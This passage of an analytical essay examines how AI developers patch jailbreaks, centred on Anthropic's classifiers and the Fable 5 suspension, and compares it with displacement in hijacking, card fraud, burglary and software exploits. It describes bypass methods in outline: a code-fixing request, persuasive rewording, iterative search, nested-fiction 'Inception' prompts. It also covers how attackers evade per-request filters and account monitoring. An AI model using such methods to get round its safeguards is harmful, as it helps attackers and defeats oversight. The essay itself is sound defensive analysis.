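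The reduction in compute is large and clear. The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few jailbreaks. If jailbreaks turned up independently, testers would find one or none in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time if the final system were no harder to break than the two-stage one, and about 12% of the time if it were no harder to break than the original. Testers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries across the three newer designs, less than half the original's rate, which is better evidence that these designs improved on the original.

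Testers in the bounty program spent about 1,736 hours on the final two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of the attacks on the original design lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. Newer models seem to lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The most capable, Opus 4.6, lost very little ability under nearly all of them, although losses tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, but developers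 can't rely on future jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. At launch, Anthropic set it up to pass requests on certain risky topics to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, a switch called a *fallback*.

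On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

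The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and mentions only the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

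The company argued that this gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It said that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially stop all new frontier model releases.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, gives no independent measurement. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested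 both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The increase in false positives is hard to avoid with this kind of bypass, because an attacker and a programmer may send exactly the same request, and a classifier that sees only the text cannot tell which of them sent it. A security expert quoted by Willison argued that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

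The patch also may not keep the information from an attacker, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The classifier mainly stops people from using this technique to reach any capabilities Fable 5 has that Opus 4.8 lacks.

### What a 99% block rate measures

Anthropic measured the blocked fraction (*d*ᵢ in the game-theory model) for one route *i*. After attackers adapt, their success rate depends on the routes that remain. If the reported technique accounted for a fifth of all successful bypasses, blocking 99% of it would stop about 20% of them.

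The patch may well block some related techniques too, as the retrained filter in Peng and colleagues' experiment did. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure for variants of the Amazon technique. We also don't know how many attempts the 99% is based on, or how much their wording varied.

Anthropic could measure resistance to the next attack by giving new testers the same goal before and after the patch and counting how many hours or queries they need to find another way through. The comparison of the four classifier systems used a similar measure. Alongside the Fable 5 patch, Anthropic announced a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks. The number of valid reports and the effort behind them would be more informative than the block rate on a technique the company already knew.

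### The safety margin as a threshold

Anthropic in effect sets a low threshold for its classifiers, so they block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a *safety margin* and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier gives a plainly harmful request a score of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, an attacker can get it through with a disguise that lowers the score by 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the disguise has to lower the score by 0.4. An attacker who can lower scores by only 0.2 could still get a 0.7 request through, but that request was probably harmless anyway. However, lowering the threshold also produces more false positives.

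Fable 5's safeguards also affected harmless users. The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the model answered it normally soon afterward. Several organizations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

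A margin protects best against poorly disguised requests. It does little against a request that looks like everyday work, because a threshold low enough to block the request would also block the everyday work. Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached only behavior inside the margin, so in its view the margin worked as intended. That conclusion depends on Anthropic's judgment of which behavior is harmless, and the government had acted as though it disagreed.

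### How severe is a jailbreak?

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach beyond the margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests inside the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. As of June 30, the company considered every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 to be minor and knew of no universal one.

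Universal jailbreaks are much worse than narrow ones because complicated crimes take many steps. Sharma and colleagues give a rough model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all *N* steps is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. A universal jailbreak undermines the assumption of independence, because a method that works for the first step will probably work for the rest. An attacker can also combine several narrow jailbreaks. In the bounty program for the prototype, no single report gave fully detailed answers to more than five of the ten questions, but the most successful participant's reports together gave them for six.

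Anthropic is drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do. *Breadth* is how many different harmful tasks it works for. *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and *discoverability* is how easily others can find or obtain the technique.

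The Amazon technique shows why one overall score could mislead. If Anthropic's account is right, the technique added almost no capability. But it would probably score high on the last two criteria, because asking a model to fix code takes little skill and after June 12 anyone could read roughly how the technique worked. The published proposal doesn't specify how to weigh the four criteria.

Capability gain also depends on what else is available to the attacker, so the same jailbreak of the same model becomes less severe as other models improve. But a technique that gives access only to trivial behavior today might work on a later, more capable model.

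### Fewer biology fallbacks, and an unreported number

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it feared the model could help somebody develop a biological weapon. On August 7, it replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The researchers had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

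Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and ambiguous content, but it did not say what share of harmful requests the classifier missed.

Without that rate, the 85% could mean different things. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 990 for harmless requests and 10 for harmful ones, an 85% drop would leave 150. Those 150 might include all 10 harmful requests, which would mean the new classifier is more accurate, or only 5, which would mean half of them now get through.

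Retraining on better examples can reduce both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones, and Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at subtle distinctions. But Anthropic's diagram of the update also shows the boundary moving to let more requests through. The company may have good reason to keep the rate of missed requests private, since attackers could use it to judge their chances, but in the 2025 study its researchers published the success rate of jailbreaks alongside the refusal rate.

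### What outside tests have found

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the most extensive independent test of these models. It first appeared in June 2026, and Franco later extended it to the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a program to attack the models with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

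| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Search that revises after each reply | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Search, counting only prompts that drew a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Fixed disguises, including the original DAN style of role-play, almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of the two models. Developers have evidently blocked much of what earlier attackers relied on. An attacker that revised its prompts succeeded far more often, usually within one or two revisions.

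Fable 5 was the hardest to jailbreak overall, but it returned nothing for 44% of the prompts in the rewording and search attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When it did reply, search worked almost as well as on Opus 4.8, so its advantage against search came mostly from not replying. It was still much more resistant to a single persuasive rewording, even among the prompts it answered.

Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 suggests that progress in one area may not carry over to another. The success rate of search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, while the success rate of persuasion on all requests rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Franco attributes the fall to targeted fixes, although the study has no direct evidence of what Anthropic did. The attacking program used a newer model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the rise in successful persuasion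 but can't easily explain why child-safety attacks became less successful.

These results provide little evidence about the July patch. The attacks on Fable 5 probably predate it, and the study didn't model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring. On cybersecurity requests, search succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.6% of the time and persuasion never did. But those requests were openly malicious, so the test could easily miss a bypass like Amazon's, in which the request looked like ordinary maintenance.

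According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report on a complaint from December 2026, a security researcher had told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and the company marked them as resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market debut, the researcher tried one of them, called Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. The report also says Anthropic didn't answer the researcher's messages.

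This is one person's secondhand account, and it doesn't establish that the technique beat the classifiers on Fable 5. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described a jailbreak with the same name, Inception, which used nested fictional scenarios and affected several companies' chatbots. If the complaint is accurate, the attacker didn't need to adapt. Companies can catch such failures by testing each new version against every previously reported attack.

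Claims on social media need even more caution. A screenshot of one harmful answer shows at most that one prompt worked once. In the 2025 challenge, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic accepted only one of the methods as clearly universal. With Fable 5, the answer in a screenshot may also have come from a weaker fallback model. A convincing demonstration would identify the model that answered, repeat the method on a fixed set of questions, and compare the answers with those of an unprotected model.

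### Do patches add up?

The case for patching is that each patch makes the next jailbreak harder to find. Testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's original classifiers, and 100 hours to find the only one for the exchange classifier. Many attackers will give up well before that, and someone who copies an old prompt from a website will usually fail.

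The case against relying on patches is that possible attacks are endless. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the independent researcher Jasmine Cui compares training on known attacks to giving a model a list of things it shouldn't do, and points out that no list is exhaustive. Anthropic largely accepts this. It expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks for its models, and says it aims to make them hard to develop and to find them first.

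Both arguments can be right, and which one matters more depends on how widely attackers share what they find. If one person spends 100 hours on a jailbreak and 1,000 others copy it, the work averages six minutes per person. A quick patch then helps a lot even if it blocks only that technique, because it stops everyone who couldn't have found the jailbreak themselves. If a well-funded group keeps its jailbreak secret, the developer may never get an example to patch.

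### Monitoring across many requests

When a filter judges each request separately, an attacker can keep trying without limit. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported automating the search for universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers. Such a search produces many blocked attempts, which is a reason to monitor across requests instead of judging each one alone.

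Blocked requests can help a company identify people who are searching for jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests, and the company reviews any account with at least five blocks in 100 requests. If the blocks are independent, an ordinary user has about a two-in-a-billion chance of triggering a review. Someone searching for a jailbreak could trigger one within minutes.

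The rule works much less well for specialists. If the classifier blocks 5% of a toxicologist's legitimate requests, the chance of a review is 56%. Widening the safety margin therefore also makes monitoring less precise, because more legitimate users collect blocks. A company can reduce the harm by having people check an account before suspending it and by giving verified professionals separate access.

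Monitoring also requires the company to keep records. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy harmed its relations with customers. An attacker can make the records less useful by spreading attempts over many accounts or practicing on a different model. A technique like the one Amazon reported might leave no blocked requests to count, since the classifiers had let the requests through.

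## Where hijackers, fraudsters and software attackers went

A company that blocks an attacker usually can't see where that person goes next. Governments, banks and police forces can sometimes see more, because they have counted many kinds of attack for years before and after a major new defense.

But a rise in other attacks doesn't prove that attackers moved to them. Those attacks may have been increasing anyway, as online fraud does when more people shop online, or investigators may have become better at noticing them.

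### Metal detectors and hijackings

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings afterward, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the detectors with three other American policies, including extra security at embassies and a retaliatory strike on Libya, and judged that the detectors were the most successful.

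A metal detector leaves a terrorist group with all its people and weapons. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes such defensive measures, which make attacks require more resources or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, which capture or kill terrorists. Enders and Sandler expected groups to allocate resources much as businesses do, shifting to a similar kind of attack if one kind began to require more resources.

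Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They combined two methods. The first, *intervention analysis*, estimates how a series of counts changed when a policy began. In its simplest form, the number of attacks of one type in quarter *t* is

*y*ₜ = *a* + *b* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *c* *D*ₜ + *e*ₜ.

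Here *D*ₜ is 0 before the policy and 1 afterward, and *e*ₜ is random variation. The policy changes the count by *c* in its first quarter. Because each quarter's count depends on the previous one, the effect then grows toward *c*/(1 − *b*) if *b* is between 0 and 1. If *b* = 0.5 and *c* = −4, there are four fewer attacks in the first quarter, six fewer in the second, and eventually eight fewer per quarter.

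The second method, *vector autoregression*, uses one such equation for each type of attack and adds the recent counts of all the other types to each equation. It can therefore detect when two types rise and fall together (economists call these complements) or when one rises as the other falls (substitutes).

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler report that metal detectors reduced hijackings and also attacks on diplomats, whom the detectors did not protect. But kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers occupy a building and hold hostages, increased. Many hijackings ended without a death, while assassinations are meant to kill, so fewer attacks in total would not necessarily have meant less harm.

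Under this method, any lasting change that began at about the same time as the detectors counts as their effect. In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba, which had been a favorite destination for hijackers, agreed to prosecute or return them, and this could explain some of the fall in hijackings. If political conflicts made kidnappings more common during the 1970s, part of that increase could also be mistaken for displacement. The data include only five years before the detectors, which makes earlier trends hard to estimate.

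Later reviewers have more readily accepted that hijackings fell than that terrorists switched to other attacks. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada concludes that detectors reduce hijackings and may shift terrorists toward other attacks, but it found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism policy. Lum (2008) argues that governments should test such policies scientifically. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but the rating does not cover effects on other kinds of attack.

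### Chip cards in the UK

A bank card's magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, which makes copied data practically useless. UK banks introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s. The chips did not protect purchases by internet, phone or mail, which require only the card's details. The industry calls fraud on these purchases *card-not-present* fraud.

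The table shows annual losses on UK cards. The figures come from Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK* for 2004, PYMNTS for 2006 to 2010, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) for later years.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Card-not-present fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7 million | £150.8 million |
| 2006 | £98.6 million | £212.7 million |
| 2008 | £169.8 million | £328.4 million |
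| 2010 | £47.6 million | £226.9 million |
| 2016 | £36.9 million | £432.3 million |
| 2018 | £16.3 million | £506.4 million |
| 2025 | £4.7 million | £423.5 million |

Chips worked well in UK shops, where losses on face-to-face purchases fell from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But chip cards still had magnetic stripes, so criminals copied UK cards and used the copies in countries without chips. Counterfeit losses rose by 72% between 2006 and 2008, after the switch to chips. This is strong evidence of geographic displacement, because the criminals used the same technique on the same cards and changed only where they spent the money. Counterfeit losses dropped once other countries adopted chips, and in 2025 they were less than 3% of their 2008 level.

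Card-not-present fraud losses more than doubled from 2004 to 2008, but this rise is harder to interpret because online shopping was also growing quickly. Electronic Payments International reports that card-not-present losses rose 243% between 2001 and 2008, while online shopping rose 524%, so losses per pound spent online fell by about 45%. The real fall was probably smaller, because the loss figures also include phone and mail orders, which are missing from the spending figures.

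Online shopping thus grew enough to account for the whole rise in losses. Displacement may still have occurred, since losses per pound spent online might have fallen further if criminals had still been able to use copied cards in British shops.

Banks also had less reason to protect online purchases. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a blog post by security researchers, the industry spent £1–2 billion on chips and PINs but comparatively little on card-not-present fraud. The researchers suggest this was because banks bore most of the losses from fraud in shops, while losses from remote fraud fell on many separate merchants. Defenders may therefore spend according to their own losses, even when attackers can easily switch to other targets.

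UK card fraud of all types totalled £594.9 million in 2025, almost the same as the £610 million lost in 2008. But people now spend far more by card, so fraud fell from about 12p to 5.7p per £100 spent. The number of card-not-present cases rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to a record 3.2 million in 2025, while the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses partly to one-time passcodes, which banks send to customers to confirm a purchase. Criminals get around this check by tricking customers into revealing the codes.

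Criminals can also persuade victims to send the money themselves. Losses from these scams rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. In some, the victim means to pay a real company or person, but the criminal supplies different account details. Banks can catch some of these by checking whether the payee's name matches the account. That check doesn't help with the others, where the victim means to pay the account holder but is buying something fake, such as an investment.

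In 2020, redirected payments made up more than half of the £420.7 million lost to such scams. By 2025, losses from redirected payments had fallen to about £139 million, while losses from fake sellers, investments, romances and advance fees had reached £437 million. Criminals switching to scams that the banks' checks can't catch could explain part of this growth, but not all of it, because losses from these other scams rose by £156 million more than losses from redirected payments fell. Victims may also take years to realize that an investment was fake, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began much earlier.

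### Chip cards in the United States

Before the United States switched to chip cards in 2015, Americans had reason to expect fraud to move elsewhere. Sullivan had warned in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* that new kinds of fraud emerged after France, the Netherlands and the UK made the change.

The first results seemed to confirm it. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reported that chip purchases rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of in-person card spending in one year. In-person fraud fell from 12.17 to 9.34 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of spending. Remote fraud rose from 15.45 to 18.71 basis points, according to Federal Reserve (2018) slides on the same survey.

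Dividing the losses by these rates shows that remote card spending grew by about 11% and in-person spending by about 3%. To adjust for that growth, the last column of the table shows how much fraud there would have been in 2016 if the 2015 rates had stayed the same.

| Type of fraud | 2015 | 2016 | 2016 at the 2015 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | $3.79 billion |
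| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | $3.77 billion |

In-person fraud was about $0.88 billion lower than expected, and remote fraud was about $0.80 billion higher. If the chips caused both changes, criminals replaced around 90% of their lost income by moving online.

That estimate assumes the remote fraud rate would otherwise have stayed level, but it had probably been rising already. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, calculated the rate for debit cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks. It rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, or about 1.3 a year, before most people were paying by chip. If the remote fraud rate on all cards would have risen by 1.3 basis points in 2016 anyway, the unexplained increase shrinks to about $0.48 billion, just over half the amount by which in-person fraud fell.

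The debit data show little sign of a later surge either. Between 2015 and 2019, the remote fraud rate on the same networks rose by about 2 basis points every two years, a little more slowly than just before the switch. Hayashi suggests that US companies were better prepared than those in countries that had switched earlier, because they had adopted tools to detect remote fraud and online shopping was already common.

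Criminals also had less reason to give up in-person fraud. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, found that the counterfeit rate on these networks fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 by 2021. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person debit spending used chips. But American cards kept their magnetic stripes, and many terminals read the stripe when a chip doesn't work, so a criminal can put copied data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip. Stolen cards also remained easy to use because these networks did not require a PIN.

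On networks that traditionally use PINs, the counterfeit rate fell from 3.2 to 1.7 basis points between 2015 and 2021. In Australia and France, it was only about 0.1 basis points in 2021. The defense worked much less well where it left the old method available as a backup.

Total US debit fraud rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. Meanwhile, remote purchases grew from 9.6% of debit transactions in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023. This shift would have increased fraud even if no criminal had changed methods. For example, if fraud is 10 basis points in shops and 20 online, and online spending rises from 20% to 50% of the total, overall fraud rises from 12 basis points to 15.

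The shift in spending doesn't explain the whole increase, because the fraud rate for remote purchases also rose. In a February 2026 update, the Kansas City Fed reported that the 2023 fraud rate for remote debit purchases on both types of network was higher than in Australia (19.2 basis points) and Europe (10.3). The rate on the PIN networks, which handle only 5% of remote debit spending, had risen by more than 10 basis points in two years. Counterfeit fraud on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks had fallen slightly, to 8.0 basis points.

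### Crime around a protected place

Criminologists have an easier comparison to make when police or residents protect a particular area, because they can look at what happens next door. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, proposed a standard measure called the *weighted displacement quotient*:

(*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀).

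*A* is the number of crimes in the protected area, *B* is the number in a surrounding buffer zone, and *C* is the number in a control area far enough away to be unaffected. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the measure began. Dividing by *C* removes changes that affected the whole region.

Suppose a town puts better locks on the houses in one neighborhood, with the following results.

| Area | Burglaries before | Burglaries after | Expected from the control area |
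|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 200 | 120 | 180 |
| Buffer | 300 | 288 | 270 |
| Control | 1,000 | 900 | – |

The numerator is 288/900 − 300/1,000 = 0.02, and the denominator is 120/900 − 200/1,000 = −0.067, so the quotient is −0.3. The locks prevented 60 burglaries in the protected area, while the buffer had 18 more than expected, which is 30% of the number prevented. Overall, the town had 42 fewer burglaries than expected. Without the control area, an observer would probably have missed the displacement, because burglaries in the buffer also fell, from 300 to 288.

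If the buffer had seen only 252 burglaries, the quotient would have been +0.3, which indicates diffusion of benefits. A quotient below −1 means that the buffer gained more crime than the protected area lost. These interpretations apply only if crime in the protected area fell relative to the control. If it barely changed, the denominator is close to zero, and a few chance burglaries can produce a huge quotient. The measure also misses burglars who travel beyond the buffer or switch to a different crime.

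Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as locks, lighting and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that when crime did move, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

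These percentages are only a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a looser standard than showing that the measure caused either one. A single evaluation could also supply several observations. And failing to find displacement doesn't show there was none, especially when offenders might have gone somewhere the evaluators didn't look.

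Police can also concentrate patrols on the few streets where most crimes occur. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of studies of such programs. On average, crime fell in the targeted areas. It also fell in nearby areas, but not by a statistically significant amount. A larger review of 65 studies by Anthony Braga and colleagues, published in 2019 for the Campbell Collaboration, also found that crime in nearby areas was more likely to fall than to rise.

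Clarke and Weisburd propose in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that crime may fall even in unprotected places, because offenders are unsure how far the extra risk extends and may decide that the crime is no longer worth the effort. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that extra security for some houses on the Kirkholt housing estate in England reduced burglaries across the whole estate.

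### Patched software and new targets

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, reported in June 2022 that at least nine of the 18 zero-days found so far that year were variants of flaws developers had already patched. By the end of the year, the count was 17 of 41. In some cases, the original patch had blocked the steps an earlier attack used without correcting the underlying mistake.

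These patches closely resemble the fitted defenses that AI developers build from reported jailbreaks. The variants show that fixing the underlying mistake could have prevented many of the later attacks. They don't prove that attackers studied each patch and worked around it, because someone else could have found a similar flaw independently.

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google threat researchers Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Products for businesses, such as firewalls and remote-access systems, accounted for 37% in 2023, according to Google's report a year earlier. They then accounted for 36 (46%) in 2024 and a record 43 (48%) in 2025. Browsers, which attackers had exploited heavily in 2021 and 2022, accounted for less than 10% in 2025.

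Zero-days in consumer products also increased, from 42 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, which is a reason to doubt that better security in browsers and phones drove attackers to business equipment. Zero-days in phones fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. Part of that rise came from attacks that needed three or more flaws to work, so stronger security can increase the number of zero-days while making each attack harder.

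Different attackers also prefer different products. State-sponsored spies used just over half of the zero-days attributed to them against security appliances and equipment at the edge of a network, while companies that sell surveillance tools concentrated on phones and browsers. Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten zero-days in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024. If these groups became more active, attacks on business equipment would increase even if nobody had stopped attacking browsers.

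Changes in detection could also create the appearance of a shift or hide a real one. Google originally counted 75 zero-days for 2024 and later found three more. Charrier and colleagues think browser security has improved, but also that attackers have become better at hiding browser attacks. Routers and security appliances usually can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an intrusion, so the 14 zero-days found in such equipment in 2025 are probably an undercount.

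The technical details give better evidence of adaptation. Browsers run web pages inside a *sandbox*, which limits the damage a malicious page can do. All the sandbox escapes from 2025 that the researchers examined went through the operating system or the graphics hardware, rather than a general weakness in the sandbox itself. Two of these attacks first exploited flaws in Chrome and then in graphics software, so the attackers were still targeting browser users but had found another way past the sandbox.

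Another group avoided the better-protected parts of a phone. It sent Samsung users malicious images that a system service would open automatically after the phone saved them. The group needed only one flaw in the image software to reach the user's photos and videos, whereas an attack on a well-defended component might need a long chain of flaws. Investigators later found several other flaws in the same image software.

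### Why many attackers stay put or give up

In practice, the cost of learning a new method has several parts, though the game-theory model represents it as a single number. A criminal with equipment for copying cards can't use it to steal from an online shop. The smallest change available was enough for card copiers to keep using their equipment. Those who copied UK cards could use the copies abroad, and American criminals could continue at home because of the magnetic stripe.

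Attackers also reuse old exploits for as long as they can. Late in 2025, Google obtained an exploit for SonicWall remote-access equipment that combined two flaws SonicWall had already patched with a new one. The attackers needed the new flaw only for the last step, gaining full control. The earlier patches still protected owners who had installed them.

A terrorist group that can hijack a plane already has weapons and people willing to take hostages, so it needs fewer new skills to carry out a kidnapping than a lone hijacker would. Motives also affect which attacks can replace a hijacking. Someone who hijacked a plane to reach Cuba would gain nothing from an assassination, but a group seeking publicity or the release of prisoners might see several kinds of attack as interchangeable.

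Criminals' ability to switch targets also depends on opportunity. Burglars have to find another suitable house and travel there, and they may know only a few neighborhoods well. Online fraudsters don't face these limits, and the growth of internet shopping gave them more targets each year, whether or not chip cards had blocked their old method.

Uncertainty about which targets are defended can deter people even from undefended ones, as it apparently did at Kirkholt. It works best when a mistake has serious consequences. A burglar who wrongly guesses that a house is unprotected may go to prison, but someone who tries a stolen card number online may lose only a few seconds.

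### When an attack is text

Copying a jailbreak takes much less skill than writing one. A person can paste it without understanding why it works, just as *Tensor Trust* players reused prompts that had beaten them. Targets are also easier to reach, because an attacker can send the same text to many chatbots from anywhere. If a prompt fails on one model, the attacker can try it on another within a minute, then look online for a newer one.

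If a chatbot answers immediately, an attacker can find out what the company has protected instead of guessing, because each attempt tests the defenses. The company can preserve some of the attacker's uncertainty by delaying a ban until it has seen several suspicious requests, so that the attacker can't tell which one caused it. Prompt injections planted in web pages give slower feedback, since the attacker may not know which agents have read them.

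A developer can block every exact copy of an attack prompt with one simple rule. Attackers can make such a rule less effective by using AI to reword the prompt as often as necessary. AI can also make new attacks easier to find. Charrier and colleagues expect it to speed up attackers' search for software flaws and their development of exploits. They expect defenders to use it to find and fix flaws too, so easier discovery won't necessarily favor attackers. Both are forecasts, and the 2025 zero-day counts don't measure how much AI contributed.

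Some parts of fraud have also become easier, while others remain hard. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, executives from BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology, write that criminals use AI to personalize scams and to fake faces when opening accounts. But criminals who can write a convincing message in seconds still need somewhere to send the money. In 2025, British banks disrupted 12,438 *money mules*, people who let criminals move stolen funds through their accounts. A defense against mules works on any scam that needs their accounts, however the scam message is worded.
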